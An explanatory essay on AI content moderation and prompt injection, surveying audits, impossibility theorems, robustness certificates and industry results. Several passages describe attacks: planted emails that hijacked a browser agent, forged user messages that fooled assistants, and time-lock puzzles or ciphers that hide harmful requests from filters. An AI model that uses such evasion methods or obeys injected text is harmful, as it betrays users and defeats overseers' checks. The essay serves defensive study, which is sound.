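Audits can make a scam unprofitable even when every copy of the scam ad fools the moderator. Suppose an advertiser posts copies one at a time, earns $5 from each, and loses his account as soon as an audit catches one. If reviewers audit a random 1% of the copies, an average of 99 get through before one is caught, earning him $495. If a new verified account costs more than that, he loses money on average. This assumes that audits are prompt, because if reviewers take a week, he can post thousands of copies before they check the first.

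Audits also measure how often the moderator is wrong, which complaints and later detections can't do reliably. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen items that the moderator allowed and find 20 bad ones, then about 0.2% of the items it allows are bad, and the true figure is probably between 0.1% and 0.3%. Unlike Google's figure for the adverts it catches, this estimate counts items that fooled every check, as long as the reviewers can recognise them.

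None of this does much to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If a criminal sends one fake invoice to one finance director, an audit of 1% of the company's email has a 1% chance of selecting it. A better safeguard is to make the payment depend on something other than the email. If the finance department must phone the supplier on a number it already has before paying into a new account, the company can keep its money even when the moderator has classified the email as harmless.

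## What has been proved possible and impossible

Phoning the supplier protects the company's money however the moderator judged the email. It is a separate question whether anyone can build a moderator that no email could fool. Since 2023, several groups have tried to answer parts of that question mathematically. Most of their theorems are about chatbots and agents, so working out which ones apply to a moderator takes some care.

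### The inseparability theorem

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, June 2026) argues that no model that processes instructions and data through the same machinery can be perfectly protected against prompt injection.

They first define what protection would mean. Let s be the developer's instructions and u the untrusted text, and let Y(s, u) be the probabilities that the model gives to its possible control decisions, such as refusing a request or calling a tool. Whenever u and u′ have the same meaning, a protected model satisfies

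Y(s, u) = Y(s, u′)

Semantic-faithful control means that texts with the same meaning have the same chance of leading to a given control decision. "The same meaning" is meant narrowly, for texts that differ only in their encoding, such as by lookalike letters or a meaningless string at the end. If the control decision is the moderator's verdict, an ad should have the same chance of approval whether or not the advertiser has swapped some Latin letters for Cyrillic ones.

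The proof begins with the problem of telling who wrote something. Suppose a detector sees one token and has to guess whether it came from the instructions or from the untrusted text, with both equally likely. Even the best possible detector is wrong with probability

P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. It is 0 if each token is equally frequent in both and 1 if they share no tokens. It equals 1 minus the sum of the smaller of each token's two frequencies. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages. With the tokenizer of Mistral-7B, an open model, the smaller frequencies added up to 0.547, so TV is 0.453 and the best detector is wrong about 27% of the time.

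That figure is for single tokens out of context. A model processes whole passages and their positions, so it can do far better. For hidden states, which take context into account, Pant and colleagues assume that the two sources overlap. In support, they measured the distance between hidden states for instructions and for user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, which was 0.61 at the start, 0.91 in the eighth layer and 0.76 at the end. But two sets of points can be close together on this measure without overlapping, so these measurements don't prove the assumption.

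The main proof then has three steps:

1. The untrusted text influences the control decision, and the model can't perfectly recover who wrote what. Any defence inside the model must therefore rely on what the model has learned.
2. There are infinitely many ways to encode the same meaning, or at least far too many to list, and training covers a finite number of them. Some version, u*, was never in the training.
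3. Nothing in the model's design forces it to treat u* like the versions it was trained on. The defence therefore can't guarantee the right decision on u*, and perfect control is impossible.

### Where the proof falls short

The third step shows only that good behaviour in training can't certify good behaviour on u*. The paper concludes from this that the model fails on u*, which doesn't follow. For example, a network trained on a few thousand sums may have learned to add correctly, even though someone who has checked only those sums can't be sure that it has. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving good behaviour by analysing the trained network's weights instead of its performance on examples.

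In an experiment in the same paper, Pant and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B strict rules for a financial service and tried five injection techniques on each. Both models refused the harmful requests every time. The attacks changed the length and wording of the replies, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't violate their property, since the models still refused. Better evidence comes from earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found meaningless strings that made several real models comply with requests they had refused. Some models clearly lack the property, then, but the theorem doesn't show that every model must.

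The property is also stricter than a platform needs. If Cyrillic letters lower the probability of "block" from 99% to 98%, the model has violated the property, but a moderator that picks the likelier verdict still blocks the ad. It could commit thousands of such violations without ever giving a wrong verdict.

The property is also too weak. It lets decisions depend on what the text means, which is necessary for a model to refuse harmful requests. But the herbal tea ad with a note claiming an exemption means something different from the ad without the note, so a moderator that accepted every such note, in any alphabet, could satisfy the property perfectly and approve the ad. The requirement that V(p, x) = V(p, x′) rules this out because it covers any two items with the same relevant facts, whatever claims they contain about themselves.

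Pant and colleagues exempt some designs from their impossibility theorem, namely those that enforce a separation between instructions and data. These include models with a separate encoder for each, models in which untrusted text can't reach the computation that controls decisions, and systems in which outside software makes the decision. The researchers count ASIDE's rotated embeddings as an early example. Being exempt doesn't prove that these designs resist manipulation, and false claims in the content can still mislead a moderator that separates instructions from data.

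### When honest and dishonest posts look the same

The formula for P holds for any two sources, so it can also compare honest authors with dishonest ones. This comparison does limit what a moderator can achieve.

In the example of the hateful slogan, suppose that as many people condemn it as endorse it. If 50% of those who condemn it and 1% of those who endorse it add "shared to condemn", TV is 0.49, and a moderator with no other information has an error rate of at least 25.5%. If half of the endorsers add the label too, TV is 0 and the lowest possible error rate is 50%, the same as tossing a coin, however the moderator is trained or designed.

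With the earlier rates of 40% and 4% for a long record of opposing racism, account history raises the total variation distance (TV) to 0.36 and lowers the best possible error rate to 32%.

The limit matters most for rules about intent. A scammer has less freedom to imitate honest advertisers, because his ad still has to sell the scam. Pant and colleagues expect an attacker with a larger computing budget to bring the two sources closer together and push the error towards 50%, but they don't prove this.

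### The defence trilemma

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model sees it, for instance by paraphrasing it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that a wrapper of this kind can't do all of the following:

- give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity)
- leave safe prompts unchanged (utility)
- make every output safe (completeness)

Prompts can be placed on a line from 0 to 1 by how harmful the model's output would be, with everything below 0.5 counting as safe. The wrapper has to leave safe prompts where they are, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If it is continuous, it can't move 0.5 while leaving every point just below it in place, so it lets 0.5 through unchanged, even though 0.5 doesn't count as safe. The same thing happens in any space of prompts that is all in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe ones. The proof checker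 Lean has verified the theory, leaving open only which cases it covers.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt exactly on the 0.5 boundary may do no harm, so they also prove that if harm rises steeply enough beyond the boundary, a continuous wrapper with limited reach leaves a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts. To test this, they mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid, with 82 cells for different kinds of prompt, and applied wrappers to the map. Before any defence, 66 cells were unsafe. For a smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost sideways instead of towards safety, the theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and all three did. A different wrapper, which could move prompts up to eight grid steps, left no unsafe cells, but it wasn't continuous, so the theorem didn't apply to it.

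A moderator that can block an item isn't continuous either. It allows one ad and blocks an almost identical one that narrowly breaks the rule. Bhatt and colleagues show that the theorem needs continuity with a similar example, a function on the line from 0 to 1 that sends every prompt from 0.5 upwards to 0. They also explicitly exclude systems whose classifiers may reject an input. The trilemma therefore doesn't apply to a moderator that can block items, although it could apply to a paraphrasing step in front of one.

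Text is discrete, not continuous, but Bhatt and colleagues also have a version for finite sets. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. If it turns the unsafe prompt u into the safe prompt w, it also leaves w unchanged, so a later system can't tell which of the two it started with. This is hardly a problem for a platform. If it replaces every blocked ad with the same removal notice, it wants the scammer's wording to disappear, and it can keep the original for investigators.

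The wrapper can move exactly the prompts at 0.5 or above only if it can identify them. The theorem does not establish whether anyone can build a moderator that does this.

### Programs and private codes

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem, an older result from the theory of computation, to filters that judge text by its meaning. The theorem is relevant because some text describes a program. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

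No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Suppose a checker could. Take any program Q and write a new one that simulates Q, without letting it touch any files, and deletes a file when the simulation ends. The new program deletes a file if and only if Q eventually stops. The checker could therefore be used to tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

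Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real filters, because real computers have limited memory and real inputs have limited length. A moderator also doesn't have to be right about every program. An app store can reject anything it can't show to be harmless, which keeps out all the bad programs but also some good ones. Undecidability rules out rejecting every bad program while accepting every good one. It has little bearing on posts and ads that contain no code.

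Their second result does hold for text of limited length. It concerns a model's output and assumes the model can encode its answer in any way the user describes. If the user might know the code, any harmless sentence could encode a forbidden one. A filter that has to block forbidden content in every possible code must therefore block everything, and otherwise it can block nothing.

People can do the same in their own posts. Two criminals can agree that a birthday greeting means "tonight", and a moderator that reads only the greeting can't detect that meaning. But a private code is little use to a scammer, because strangers have to understand his ad.

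Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user requests the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations. Each part is harmless by itself, so there is no basis for the filter to block it. A moderator that reviews posts one at a time has the same weakness when posts are harmful only in combination.

### Hiding a request in a puzzle

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can hide a harmful request from a filter without any private agreement with the model. The filter is fast and screens prompts for a slower, more powerful model. The method uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, however many computers the solver has.

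The main example is repeated squaring. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large primes to get n, chooses a starting number r, and asks for

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

This means squaring r a total of t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Take n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5. The squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. The maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so she can take a shortcut. She divides the exponent, 2^5 = 32, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, keeps the remainder, 12, and works out 2^12 mod 33, which is also 4. The shortcut saves no work with numbers this small, but it saves nearly all of it with a huge n and a billion squarings. Anyone who can't factor n has to do the squarings one after another.

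The attacker uses the puzzle's answer as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A text generator normally makes random choices as it writes, but the attacker uses these bits to make the choices, so the generator produces an innocent-looking prompt. The powerful model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

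The theorem requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. It proves that such a model can exist, but not that anyone uses one. The newest version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues in response that an outside filter should work for every model, so one exception is enough. The 2025 paper also has variants that defeat much stronger filters, but in those the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for the attacker to use. Quanta Magazine's headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the theorem supports.

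Real filters have a cruder form of this weakness. Ball and colleagues tried 1,097 jailbreak prompts on two small filter models. Llama Guard let through 34% of them, and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts with a simple cipher, the figures rose to 88% and 92%. A larger model can often decode text that a small one can't. But for an attack to succeed, the larger model behind the filter must still decode the request and comply with it.

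Whether the theorem matters to a moderator depends on who reads the items afterwards. A person who sees an ad won't extract a puzzle from its choice of words, so the theorem doesn't limit a moderator that judges what people will see. It is more relevant if AI agents read the items, or if a detector that uses little compute screens them for a larger moderator. Even then, the theorem applies only if the agent or the larger moderator behaves like the model in the proof.

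### Whether the puzzles are still hard

The argument depends on time-lock puzzles staying hard, and in late 2026 AI systems overturned or weakened several beliefs about which problems are hard. The most famous was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in October. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial, the usual standard for a fast algorithm. Ball and colleagues rely on time-lock puzzles and one-way functions, not on this hypothesis. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and they only have to withstand polynomial-time attacks.

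Factoring is closer to the puzzle, because anyone who can factor n can use the maker's shortcut. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) covers a November proof by Google's Cogentic system that improved a 1992 guarantee on how long factoring takes. Mathematicians already had methods that seemed to run about that fast, but they couldn't prove it. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to factor the numbers used in RSA, the encryption system that the puzzle's n comes from.

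On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, so it isn't publicly known whether RSA is among them. Three days earlier, US agencies had said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

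Some other time-lock puzzles depend not on factoring but on a version of "learning with errors", a problem about grids of points called lattices. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks versions of this problem with extra algebraic structure, but it beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, reports that the cryptographers who reviewed the work wrote that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers, and that its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

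The assumption therefore still looks sound, though less so for the version with RSA numbers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes the general point that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break a cryptographic system. If someone did break every kind of time-lock puzzle, this impossibility proof would no longer apply, but that wouldn't give anyone a reliable filter.

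### Certificates against small changes

Some theorems give a moderator guarantees. A robustness certificate proves that no change of a stated kind and size to the content can alter the verdict. CaMeL's guarantee covers only which tools a system calls and where data goes, not the verdict.

Randomised smoothing is one way to get a certificate. The system makes many randomly altered copies of an input, judges each one and takes the majority result. SmoothLLM does this to stop jailbreaks that add a string of characters to a forbidden request, because a few random changes to the string can often stop it working.

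Its newest certificate, from *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), assumes that changing at least k characters of the string will probably stop the attack. The original certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out formally, assumed that this would always stop it. In both cases the rest is a calculation about votes. If each of N copies independently resists the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of them resist is

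Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With 11 copies and an α of 0.8, the guarantee is 98.8%. If changing k characters stops the attack only 80% of the time, α could be as low as 0.64, and the guarantee falls to 83%. If α is 0.4, the vote blocks the attack only 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

A false claim in plain English is much less fragile. "The compliance team approved this ad" is still readable with a few letters wrong, so α may be close to zero, in which case the certificate offers almost no protection.

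A moderator can apply smoothing to whole words instead. Suppose it judges many copies of a post, and each copy keeps every word with a probability of 20% and blanks out the rest. If someone replaces r words, only the copies that keep at least one of those words can change their vote. Their share is 1 − 0.8^r. If 95% of the copies originally voted to block the post, replacing two words can change at most 36% of the votes, and at least 59% will still be for blocking. This is a guarantee in the full sense, because it holds for any two replacements, however clever. (It assumes that the moderator knows the exact vote shares. In practice it would estimate them from a sample, which adds a small chance of error.)

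Three replacements could change up to 49% of the votes, so the guarantee covers at most two. Keeping only 5% of the words would extend the guarantee to 11 replacements, but the moderator would then have to judge a 100-word ad from about five words at a time.

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects against added text. To guard against up to d extra tokens at the end of an item, the system checks the whole item, then the item without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. It blocks the item if the checker flags any of these versions. If an attacker adds d or fewer tokens to the end of an ad that the checker would block, one of the versions is the original ad, so the system blocks the item whether the added text is a command, a lie or gibberish.

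This is one of the few guarantees that cover false self-descriptions, but it also gets honest users' posts blocked. Suppose someone quotes a hateful slogan and ends with a sentence condemning it. Erase-and-check removes that sentence, checks the slogan alone and blocks the post. Because true labels are discounted along with false ones, the platform can't apply the exceptions in its own rules. The method also needs far more checks if the extra tokens could be anywhere. For an item of 100 tokens, removing every combination of up to three takes 166,751 checks.

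### When the attacker writes the whole item

These certificates cover only limited changes to a fixed item. That makes sense for a forbidden request with a string added to the end, because the attacker wants an answer to that request. A scammer doesn't need to keep any particular ad. If the moderator blocks one version, he can make the same false promise in completely different words, and the certificate for the old ad doesn't cover the new one.

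The new ad may even get its own certificate, because smoothing certifies that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If the scammer finds wording that gets an "allow" vote on 95% of the copies, the same calculation guarantees that the moderator will also allow every version with one or two words replaced.

A small change can also alter the correct verdict. Replacing one word turns "This tea cures diabetes," which breaks a rule against false medical promises, into "No tea cures diabetes," which doesn't. A moderator with a certificate covering one-word replacements would have to give both the same verdict, so it would get one of them wrong.

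Certificates are more useful when the attacker controls only a small part of the item. For example, a rival who can add one short review to an honest seller's page can't rewrite the rest of it, so a limit on the effect of a few words is worth having. Certificates could also help against a known scam that people repost with minor edits.

| Result | What it establishes | Main assumptions | Does it apply to a moderator? |
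|---|---|---|---|
| Inseparability theorem | Finite training can't certify that encoding never affects control decisions | Instructions and data share the same machinery, with no enforced separation | Yes, to most moderators built on language models, but it doesn't prove that an attack exists or cover false claims |
| Error formula for honest and dishonest authors | No moderator can do better than ½(1 − TV) | Both groups are equally large, and the moderator has only the evidence counted in TV | Yes, especially for rules about intent |
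| Defence trilemma | A rewriting wrapper can't be continuous, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe | The prompt space is in one piece, and the wrapper can't refuse | No, if the moderator can block items |
| Undecidability | No algorithm judges the behaviour of every program correctly | Unlimited memory, and no errors of either kind | Not strictly, but it is a warning for items that contain code |
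| Private codes | A filter must block everything or nothing | The model can use any code, and the reader may know it | To coded messages between people who know each other, but hardly to scams |
| Time-lock puzzles | A fast filter can't detect some harmful prompts | The puzzles are hard, and the model behind the filter decodes and obeys them | Not when people are the readers, but possibly to a fast detector or when AI agents read the items |
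| SmoothLLM | A majority vote resists an added string with a calculable probability | Small changes to the string usually stop it working | Barely, because plain-language claims survive small changes |
| Word-level smoothing | Replacing up to r words can't change the verdict | The original item is fixed, and its vote has a wide margin | Yes, but it helps little when the attacker writes the whole item |
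| Erase-and-check | Up to d added tokens can't rescue an item that the checker would block | The additions are short, and the checker catches the original | Yes, even against short false labels, but it ignores true ones too |

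## Can the problem be solved, or only reduced?

The theorems limit what a moderator can do when honest and dishonest items look alike, but they don't establish how rare successful attacks could become. Security researchers and AI companies disagree about that, and they often mean different things by "solved". Most of them are discussing prompt injection in AI agents, so their arguments apply only partly to moderators.

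### A risk that never quite goes away

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its powers for him. Programmers can usually fix one by making it check whose authority is behind each request. In his December 2025 warning for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data on which to base such a check. He advises companies to treat prompt injection as a lasting risk and to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. Where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. The agency's later advice also concentrates on limiting damage. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged companies to isolate AI agents,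 oversee them and restrict their access.

OpenAI, which sells such agents, reached a similar conclusion two weeks after David C. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker the company built to test the agent in its web browser. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expects to make attacks rarer and more expensive.

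In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, says that automated attacks can find obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic".

Contributors to OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, also blame the architecture. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises an OWASP report that traces the problem to the single stream of tokens that a model receives. At a conference in June 2026, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel told companies to concentrate on containing attacks until models and the software around them can enforce firm boundaries, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports. Fogel seems more open to the possibility of a cure than David C is. Bruce Schneier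 and Barath Raghavan, whom Willison (2025) quotes, are less open to it than David C. They argue that every proposed fix opens another way in, since attackers can copy a developer's markers or claim priority for their own text.

Many people who hold this view recommend designing around the problem. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent operating without human approval should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted content, it can reach private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Willison, in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes the rule as a sign that another large laboratory considers the problem unsolved. But a moderator that reads posts and issues verdicts without access to private data already satisfies the rule, and it can still be manipulated into approving a scam.

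A language model receives its instructions and the content it reviews in the same stream of tokens, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee it will resist every attack. But this doesn't show whether one attack in ten will work or one in a million. People also receive orders and information through the same eyes and ears, and most of them don't obey every instruction they read.

### Separating instructions from data

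Some researchers still hope to separate trusted instructions from untrusted content in language models, much as parameterised queries separate commands from data in databases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends building this separation into the architecture, with cryptographic proof of where text came from when feasible. Pant and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only designs without enforced separation.

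The history of SQL injection gives these researchers some encouragement. According to David C, the attack peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare on websites. He means this as a warning to companies now putting language models into everything, but it also shows that a widespread flaw can be fixed.

Separation could do a lot against hijacking, but it is harder to protect verdicts this way because a moderator has to use what the item says. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. That statement is not a command, so there is no instruction to separate. The agent needs to know whether the department head really approved the refund. If it ignored everything in the email, it would be safe from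 a false approval but would also ignore a true one.

One proposal is to judge an agent's actions by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same flow of information can be proper in one setting and improper in another. Whether an action is proper depends on who asked for it, who receives the result, whose interests it affects, what it involves and under what authority it is taken, and an attacker can lie about any of these.

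To test current defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of ordinary business emails. One email in each pair contained a claim of authority, such as a company policy that let the recipient's AI assistant reply, and the other contained a neutral request. Two detectors from Meta distinguished the emails about as well as chance. The researchers then told an assistant only to summarise the emails, so it should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and a version trained with SecAlign to resist injections replied to 88.2%. Both models replied to the neutral emails almost as often, so most of these failures came from a general tendency to reply rather than from the false claims.

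False claims worked far more often once an attacker could revise them. In 150 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to another copy of itself and rewrote them after each failure, up to 15 times in each of three attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user.

Better architecture could catch a forged message, for instance by checking whether the user ever sent it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that signatures, outside records or a question to the user can settle some claims, but they object that no set of checks covers every claim an attacker might make. If a true claim and a false one look identical after all the checks, an agent must act on both with the same probability p. It then wrongly accepts the false claim with probability p and wrongly refuses the true one with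 probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

They acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that such a pair will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can check. So architecture still matters a good deal for moderators, mainly because it can increase the number of claims that someone can check. For example, a platform can build a lookup for advertisers' exemptions, but not for whether a user meant a slur ironically.

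More background can also help. In another test, a user let an agent handle certain requests from a colleague, and the colleague then asked for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time with no history, and 7.0% of the time after seeing some legitimate requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker could shape the history too, much as a scammer might run honest ads for months before a dishonest one.

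### Waiting for better models

The case that the problem can be solved in practice rests on how quickly attack success rates fell in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one likely reason. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks, so each side had to keep up with the other. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

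The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning had worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but now worked less than 10%. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities, which suggests the model wasn't simply refusing more work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports even better results for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when auto mode checks its actions. An outside company made 720 attempts to hijack the agent, and none succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested. Anthropic's Cat Wu told Willison in an interview that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison also describes a public challenge in which 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody got it to reveal its secret.

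OpenAI expects this to continue. In its March 2026 article on social engineering, it predicted that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist such manipulation better than a human agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests with emails provide some support for this. When they told the attacker to use only persuasive arguments, with no forged messages or claims of prior agreement, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, though it succeeded 79% of the time against the older GPT-5.2. (The attacker sometimes broke these rules, so the 79% figure is probably too high.) Claude could resist pressure quite well, but it had no way to know that a quoted message was forged.

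GPT-Red is also one of the better reasons to doubt that the problem can be solved. In a copy of an earlier public contest, human attackers beat GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red beat it in 84%. A model that people rarely fool may therefore be much weaker against an automated attacker. GPT-Red also developed attacks in a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used them on the real one. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but other people can build automated attackers, and those should improve as models do.

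The 0.05% figure comes from the attacker that helped train the model, so it may not hold for an attacker that uses different methods. The experiments that Zorz reported in November 2026 raise the same concern, since a larger collection of similar training attacks often produced a weaker defence. Anthropic's 720 attempts are limited in a similar way, because the testers had tuned their attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

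Willison wants more independent confirmation. He notes that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. Even if the attempts were independent of one another, they would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.05%, or 500 successes in a million. In late August, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way around auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. Willison later agreed that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because it relied on a malicious download instead of instructions to the model, but it still let the attacker run his code.

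Price also pushes high-volume moderators towards cheaper models. OpenAI says that resisting manipulation with a highly intelligent model isn't always feasible or cost-effective. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports the company's October 2026 results for GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT customers get, and GPT-6 Luna, which free users get. On a test of whether they put the right instructions first, Sol scored 99.99% and Luna 99.79%, so Luna failed roughly 20 times as often. On injections hidden in outside content, Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80%.

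### Are people any harder to fool?

Perhaps an AI moderator doesn't need to be immune to manipulation, and only has to do as well as the people who would otherwise review the items. Companies that let customer service staff issue refunds know that some customers will lie, so they limit the refunds and watch for suspicious patterns rather than look for staff who can't be deceived. OpenAI uses this comparison, and says it wants people to trust its browser agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

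A fair test would give the same deceptive posts to trained human moderators and an AI moderator, and count both wrongful blocks and wrongful approvals. The closest comparison so far concerns coding. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced a request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

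The testers also became less careful as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so requiring people to approve whatever it allowed would still have let 110 through.

These numbers measure inattention more than gullibility, because the testers were busy with other work and nobody tried to persuade them that the command was safe. A content moderator, whose whole job is to judge items, might look harder. Anthropic's own data suggest this, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its permission requests. The study also counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones.

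### The same reader everywhere

Even if human and AI moderators made equally many mistakes, an attacker could exploit the AI's more. Suppose a scammer wants to post 1,000 ads. If a different human moderator reviews each ad and 5% of them are fooled, about 50 ads get through. If one model reviews every ad instead, and 5% of possible wordings always fool it, a scammer who writes 1,000 different versions also gets about 50 through. But if he keeps trying until one works, which takes 20 attempts on average, he can reuse that wording for the rest and get about 980 through.

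The example slightly exaggerates the model's weakness. Real models don't always give the same answer twice, and a platform can look for repeated text. Human moderators also share training and guidelines, so one lie may fool many of them. Still, a platform may run the same model on every post, so a trick that works on the model can affect many more posts than one that fools a single moderator.

Text written to manipulate one model sometimes works on others. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails that their attacker had written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent them, unchanged, to other companies' models. The success rate was 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. If moderators share this weakness, a scammer who finds a lie that works on one platform could reuse it on another.

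Using one model everywhere also makes repairs faster. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new kind of attack, the company can retrain the model and send the new version to every user, whereas a platform would have to retrain thousands of human moderators. Whether faster repairs are enough depends on how many wrong verdicts an attacker can get before anyone notices.

### What people mean by "solved"

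Some of these disagreements would disappear if people said which standard they had in mind. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved, and in July 2026 that its newest model failed on 0.05% of attacks. These claims are consistent, because a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), a September guide for the advertising trade, says in its summary that it will explain "why no fix exists", which is also compatible with a low failure rate. Other disagreements concern what will happen or what designers can build, and better evidence could settle them.

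| One view | Another view | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: prompt injection will probably never be fully solved | The Decoder: Opus 5 may have solved it in browsers | Mostly meaning: a guarantee, or no successes in a test |
| Anthropic: auto mode is safer than typical human approval | Willison: it is better, but still misses 11% of dangerous commands | Meaning: they accept the same figures and apply different standards |
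| Wu: Anthropic has mitigated almost every attack | Willison: the results need independent confirmation | Fact: whether the low rates hold against new attacks |
| Fogel: contain attacks until systems can enforce boundaries | David C: a fix like the one for SQL injection may never come | Fact: whether anyone can build such a system |
| *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*: separate instructions from content | Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian: isolation also discards true claims | Fact: how much of the work depends on claims in the content |

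Anthropic doesn't claim a guarantee either. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. But it still warns in its article that the system "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

People who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether to use a moderator, because they may differ on how much harm is acceptable. A joke forum can probably tolerate one wrong verdict in a thousand, since users will report the worst posts and a volunteer can remove them. A clinic whose triage system makes mistakes at the same rate may leave an emergency at the bottom of the queue.
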